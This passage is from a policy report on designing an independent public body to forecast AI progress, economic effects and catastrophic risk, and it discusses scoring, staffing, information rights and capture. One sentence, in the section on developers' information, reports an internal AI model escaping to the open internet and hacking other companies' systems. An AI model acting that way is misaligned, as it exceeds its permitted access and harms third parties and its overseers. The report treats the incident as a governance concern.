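LEAP's experts disagree widely, whatever their occupation. A quarter of them predict that AI-discovered drugs will make up at least 50% of new American drug sales in 2040, and another quarter predict 10% or less. If a government staffed a new office entirely with independent experts, they would disagree in the same way, and whoever chose them would partly determine the office's forecasts.

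### Capabilities, economic effects and catastrophes

| Premise | Capability | Economic effects | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake bends forecasts one way | No | Yes, for a finance minister | No |
| Outsiders can get the information | With the developer's consent | Mostly, from public statistics | With the developer's consent |
| Outturns are frequent and agreed | Frequent but disputed | Yes, though AI's share is unclear | No |
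| The past is a guide | For a year or two | Partly | Hardly |
| Someone answers to the forecast | Barely, in the EU | Yes | Barely, in the EU |
| Removing the stake removes most error | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unknown |

The analogy is strongest for forecasts of economic effects, where the two cases are nearly the same. A chancellor with little fiscal headroom would gain by assuming that AI will raise productivity, just as earlier finance ministers gained by assuming faster growth. Official statistics will show whether the growth came, and whether some of the boldest claims by company leaders were right. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, forecast that American white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. Statisticians will be able to count those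 jobs, but not to say exactly how many jobs AI created or removed.

But the case for a new institution is weakest here, because fiscal councils already do this work. They lack a good source of capability forecasts for their economic models, and politicians who use the results. Douglas Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

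Short-range capability forecasts come next. They suffer from poor measurement and restricted access, and governments could improve both. Results would arrive within a year or two, so a public body could soon build a track record, or lose credibility if its forecasts were poor.

Whether a risk forecast can be scored depends on how often the harm occurs. Frauds and cyberattacks that use AI are common enough to score predictions about them, provided victims report the incidents. Extinction and other unprecedented catastrophes have no past cases to score forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views of long-term risks, so a government can't identify the best judges of catastrophe by picking the people who predicted benchmark scores well.

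Discussion hasn't settled the matter either. The 2022 tournament brought experts and superforecasters together, with prizes for accuracy, in the hope that they would converge. On most risks they did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity worked together on their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far. An official body could publish both figures and the reasons for them, since a single number in between would give a false impression of agreement.

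### Existing forecasters or a public body

Academic and non-profit forecasters already do much of what an official one would do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a year of predictions with the results. The online post *Frontier Watch* claims that no widely cited estimate of how close AI is to superintelligence comes from anyone without a financial stake in the answer. Even if that is right, it is a poor description of AI forecasting as a whole.

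Several competing groups also have advantages over a single official forecaster. No minister can appoint their leaders or cut their budgets, and a mistake by one of them doesn't become the basis of government policy. They can correct themselves quickly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its misreported voting question. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that civil servants would forecast better. A public body would draw on the same small pool of experts and probably share their blind spots.

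Supporters of a public body think good forecasts are not enough if officials lack the means to use them. IFP argues that very rapid AI progress will be impossible to manage without a state authority trusted by other governments, political parties, industry and the public. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the American testing institute, at least $84 million a year, the freedom to post staff inside AI companies and a direct line to a senior official. It also warns against creating a regulator that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

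Only a government can give a forecaster a legal right to developers' information or require ministers to respond to its findings. These powers are the best argument for a public body, and that argument holds whether or not developers' forecasts lean one way. But the main proposals would not create an independent forecaster. IFP's enlarged CAISI would also advise on policy, write risk guidelines and have contracts with the companies it monitored, and each of these roles would give it a stake in what it forecast. The office Policy Exchange proposes would audit the government's readiness. Negele and colleagues recommend that the president of the European Commission request a single report on preparing for AGI, which nobody would have to update when the forecasts changed.

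*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science in June 2026, offered policymakers several possible futures and stated that it was not government policy. Scenarios can help officials plan, but without probabilities they can't be scored for accuracy. A public forecasting body with no better access than Epoch or the Forecasting Research Institute would add little to what those groups already publish, and ministers would control its budget.

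## What an independent AI forecasting body would need

Several groups have designed new public bodies for AI, but few of the designs would produce forecasts that anyone could later score. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), written for Policy Exchange, the former Downing Street adviser Ed de Minckwitz proposed an Office for Superintelligence. City AM compared the office with the OBR, but the comparison is loose because the OBR neither advises public bodies nor audits the government's preparations. De Minckwitz also wanted a council of AI ministers from every department to write rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Those ministers would need a forecast of AI progress, and an office that had advised on the plans would have a reason to defend forecasts that suited those plans.

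American proposals mostly build on CAISI, the federal institute that tests AI models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, described a much larger version in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Its director could put AI threats into the president's daily intelligence briefing and issue emergency warnings. These warnings would be risk forecasts, but most would be secret, so outsiders could not count how many came true. Another FAS proposal, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, would have a Commerce Department office collect reports of dangerous capabilities, which is closer to detection than to forecasting.

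*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, proposed a more regular process in which CAISI would send senior officials a quarterly report on AI development and competition, with a classified annex. The report would draw partly on confidential reports that companies volunteered. Mahmood argues that a small office could have foreseen AI's current energy shortage years ago by extending straight lines on graphs. A fair test of this method would also count trends that did not continue, since the claim is easy to make about one that did.

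Two proposals rely mainly on forecasts. In 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague suggested that the British government regularly poll a panel of outside experts on AI progress, according to *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*. They took the idea from a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago's business school. Abaluck (2026) goes much further in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. AI models called evaluators would read every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes, then estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development.

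### Making forecasts or checking them

A public body could make its own forecasts, as the OBR does, or assess the forecasts that developers make. Assessing forecasts takes fewer staff, and the EU's code of practice already provides some to assess, because developers that sign it must estimate when they will reach their next tier of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls for outsiders to challenge the assumptions behind influential AI forecasts and compare the predictions with results. It adds that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

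A body that only checks developers' forecasts needs those forecasts to be definite. If a developer gave a range of dates from 2027 to 2035, the forecast would be hard to fault but would tell the government very little. A body that made its own forecasts could choose the questions and give specific numbers, even when developers preferred to stay vague.

Some researchers favour an arrangement like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which separate groups build models and a central body summarises them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. An AI panel would face this pressure from both governments and developers. It could reduce the danger by publishing each group's forecast alongside that group's past record, instead of negotiating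 a single text.

### Choosing the questions

Abaluck wants every question to be as precise as a contract in a betting market. In his example, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, for general use before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. They would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to the model is a substantial cause.

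The answer would be hard to dispute, but the question may never be resolved. If OpenAI adds the safeguards in response to the forecast, the condition isn't met and the forecast can't be scored, so an effective warning can't be shown to have been accurate. The OBR's forecasts are also conditional, but the OBR can at least estimate afterwards how much of its error came from later policy changes.

Abaluck would therefore have the evaluators also forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. A good record on these would show that inside information helped and that the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. It would be weak evidence that their disaster forecasts were accurate, because short-run accuracy hardly correlated with views of long-term risk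 among human forecasters, and nobody knows whether AI evaluators would differ.

Questions also need to matter to someone's decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how AI progress would change under different policies, and give examples of events that should make governments rethink their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. As with Anthropic's index, whether that had happened would depend on what counts as automation. The forecasting body would have to settle on a definition, and name somebody other than the developer to apply it, before publishing a probability.

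### Scoring twenty forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result. With $p_i$ for the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

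Suppose a new body makes 20 forecasts that AI will pass some milestone by a given date. It gives each an 80% chance, and 10 come true. Each success adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each failure $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the Brier score is 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time. The bias is the average probability minus the share of events that happened:

$$0.80 - 0.50 = 0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{sampling error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

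The body over-predicted progress by 30 percentage points, give or take about 22 (two standard errors). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a forecaster whose 80% forecasts were well calibrated would see 10 or fewer successes in only about one in 400 sets of 20 forecasts.

Smaller biases take far longer to find. If about half the events happen and the results are independent, two sampling errors come to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

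| Questions settled each year | Margin of error after 5 years (points) | Years until the margin falls to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±26 | 33 |
| 10 | ±14 | 10 |
| 20 | ±10 | 5 |
| 100 | ±4 | 1 |

A body that answered three questions a year could have an average error of zero after five years and still have a true bias of 26 points in either direction. It would need 30 years to show that its bias was below 10 points, and by then its staff, its methods and the technology it forecasts would have changed.

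Even 100 questions can contain little evidence if the same advance in AI settles most of them. With an average correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine, and no number of further questions would raise that above ten. The body would have to spread its questions over many subjects and years. Updating the same forecast every week would keep readers informed but would add hardly anything to the test.

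The body should also score all capability questions in the same direction, so that a higher probability always means more progress, and keep forecasts of harm separate. If half the questions were about AI reaching a milestone and half about it falling short, over-predicting progress would push the errors in opposite directions, and the average would hide the bias.

The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. If an event's true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. When the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who underestimates it tenfold, at 0.1%, can expect a score of 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse than the 0.00990 expected for a correct forecast.

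### Appointing leaders

An AI forecasting body would need the same checks on appointments, money, staff, data, methods and publication described earlier, but the American proposals mostly cover money and staff. FAS would make its centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. A director who needed the president's confidence would find it harder to publish a forecast that embarrassed the White House. A fixed term and a legislative veto, as at the OBR, would help. But the Treasury still runs recruitment for the OBR's forecasters, according to the OBR's annual report, and a technology department running the equivalent search would often also be trying to attract AI companies.

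Mahmood wants Congress to write CAISI's mission into law, partly to protect it from later administrations. His version would bar CAISI from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, which shows that a statute can also lock in the current government's preferences.

The OBR also has an advisory panel of 26 outside economists and budget experts who scrutinise its methods, according to the Institute for Government. An AI body could use a similar panel to hear from developers' staff without giving them a say in its forecasts.

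### Competing for staff

The American government can't match what AI companies pay. Mahmood puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200 a year, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Federal employees may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which discourages people in the industry from joining. That rule is worth keeping for forecasters, though, because someone with a large holding in Anthropic or OpenAI would have the stake that the new body was meant to remove.

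Governments have found partial ways around the pay limits. Britain exempted AISI from the usual civil service caps, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre, which is a private organisation with a long-term government contract and more freedom over hiring. The centre's independence would depend on who could cancel the contract.

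The large budgets in these proposals mostly pay for testing. FAS's centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and it would need computers secure enough to hold secrets that others would try to steal, such as a model's internal parameters. IFP estimates CAISI's current budget at about $15 million and allows $350,000 for each employee, including overheads. On IFP's assumptions, a forecasting body that relied on other people's tests, with 30 technical staff and five support staff, would cost about $16 million a year, including modest sums for computing and outside contracts. It could fill most posts with statisticians and experienced forecasters, but would still need a few people who had trained large models and could tell when a developer's explanation was poor.

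### Rights to developers' information

Current laws and promises give outsiders some information, though hardly any of it comes with forecasting in mind.

| Source | What it provides | Limit for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to test models and impose fines. | The powers serve to check compliance and investigate serious risks. |
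| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks that cover internal use, and whistleblowers have protection. | No specific disclosures about automated research |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers publish similar frameworks. | No specific disclosures about automated research |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Developers would send the Commerce Department confidential risk summaries, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. | It covers risks and incidents more than the pace of progress. |
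| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges of September 2026 | Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. | The companies can withdraw. |

The EU has the strongest powers in the table. They are especially important because European governments have no leading developers of their own and often rely on outside sources to judge technical claims, as CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI* points out. But an official who obtained documents for an investigation could not simply pass them to a forecasting office. As of early 2026, Britain had no law requiring developers to submit models for evaluation, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

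IFP says that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. It wants developers to publish much more, including how they divide their computing power, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and how often people review the work they delegate to AI. A forecaster would most like to have these figures. Yet IFP opposes requiring developers by law to publish them, and would reserve legal mandates for information about managing risk. It also argues that the leading companies already know most of the industry-wide technical figures. If that is true, giving a public forecaster a confidential right of access would do developers little harm.

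Keeping the secrets would be harder. Abaluck would run the evaluators on computers with no outgoing connection and release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. But a probability can also reveal information. If a named company's forecast chance of passing a milestone jumps from 30% to 70% after an inspection, its rivals learn that the inspectors found something. The body could combine several companies in one figure and publish on fixed dates, though its forecasts would then be slower and less detailed. It could also unseal each explanation once the model was on sale. Until then, outsiders would see the probability but not the reasoning, so they could not do the kind of checking that Sarma and colleagues want.

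### Who has to respond

Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, argue that Congress has more expert advice than it can use. America had over 1,800 think tanks, while the staff of congressional committees had shrunk by 35% between 1985 and 2015. Their proposed office would sit inside Congress and help members with immediate needs, such as a quick technical analysis of a draft bill. Their diagnosis also applies to an AI forecasting body, though the office they propose would not be one. Congress would probably not use a forecast that wasn't tied to a bill or budget.

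One remedy is to let policymakers request the forecasts they need. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, on forecasting for national security, proposes a simple procedure for this, followed by reviews of how the forecasts affected their decisions. A stronger version would borrow the EU's rule for fiscal councils and give a named minister two months to reply publicly whenever a forecast crossed a preset threshold.

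Abaluck's automatic trigger would give the forecaster far more power than the OBR has. It would also give developers a strong reason to hide information, and he proposes civil and criminal penalties for doing so. The trigger also has a statistical problem, because he suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of several separate risks. Suppose there are five risks, each truly 5%, and the evaluators estimate each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 7.3%, so the headline would overstate the largest risk even if every individual forecast were unbiased. A government could correct for this only if it knew how large the errors were, and learning that from the validation questions would take years.

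### Capture

A small field makes capture likely even without bribery or threats. The body's analysts would come from developers, hope to work for them later, or have friends there. Transformer reports complaints that the fellowships that place technologists in Congress often have industry links, and that Meta and Google alone spent more than $42 million on lobbying in a year. Developers also help to write the rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

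Replacing the analysts with AI would still leave the body dependent on AI developers, who own the best models. RAND's researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their report on forecasting, and directed, checked and revised the text themselves. Abaluck proposes using AI evaluators from several developers and keeping secret from developers which ones are in use. In his analysis, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than proven superforecasters, so he would keep human forecasters alongside them for now.

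Banning staff from owning shares in AI developers, and making them wait before joining one, would help keep the body independent, though both rules would shrink the pool of recruits. A public record of scored forecasts would expose bias whatever its cause, but only after enough questions had been resolved.

### False authority

An official number can make people more confident than the evidence allows. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says that institutions cannot rely on any single forecast and should prepare for AI progress to slow, continue or accelerate. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that, because experts disagree enormously about when powerful AI will arrive, governments should build the capacity to respond across many possible futures, as Dutch flood planners do, without betting on which is likeliest.

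This is a good reason to publish ranges and dissenting forecasts, but a weaker reason to stop forecasting, because governments still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of preparation and when. According to the same paper, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, so somebody already has to estimate dates and probabilities. A public forecast with a track record would at least let others challenge those estimates.

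### Slowness and duplication

By the early 1990s, a typical study by the Office of Technology Assessment took 18 months, according to Tudor and Warner. If AI's hacking horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about 14-fold over 18 months, almost six-fold over a year and about 56% over a quarter. Mahmood's quarterly report is therefore a more sensible minimum than an annual one. Public bodies can work faster than the American office did. Germany's parliamentary technology assessors published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer.

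To forecast quickly, the body would also need access to new models as soon as they are released. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still couldn't use it, according to IFP. A forecasting body in the same position would have to rely on public information.

The more practical objection in Britain is that a new body could duplicate existing work. The government already has AISI's trend estimates and a set of official scenarios, and in June 2026 it added an institute to study AI's economic effects (UK government, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)*, 2026). The Treasury and the technology department run the institute jointly, so it isn't an arm's-length body. Internationally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, and it narrowed its scope partly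 to complement the UN's new panel.

A government could avoid most of the overlap by paying an existing group to answer a fixed list of 20 or more questions a year and publish its scores. This would cost little and could start within months. But a contractor would have no legal right to developers' information, and ministers could let the contract lapse after a forecast they disliked.
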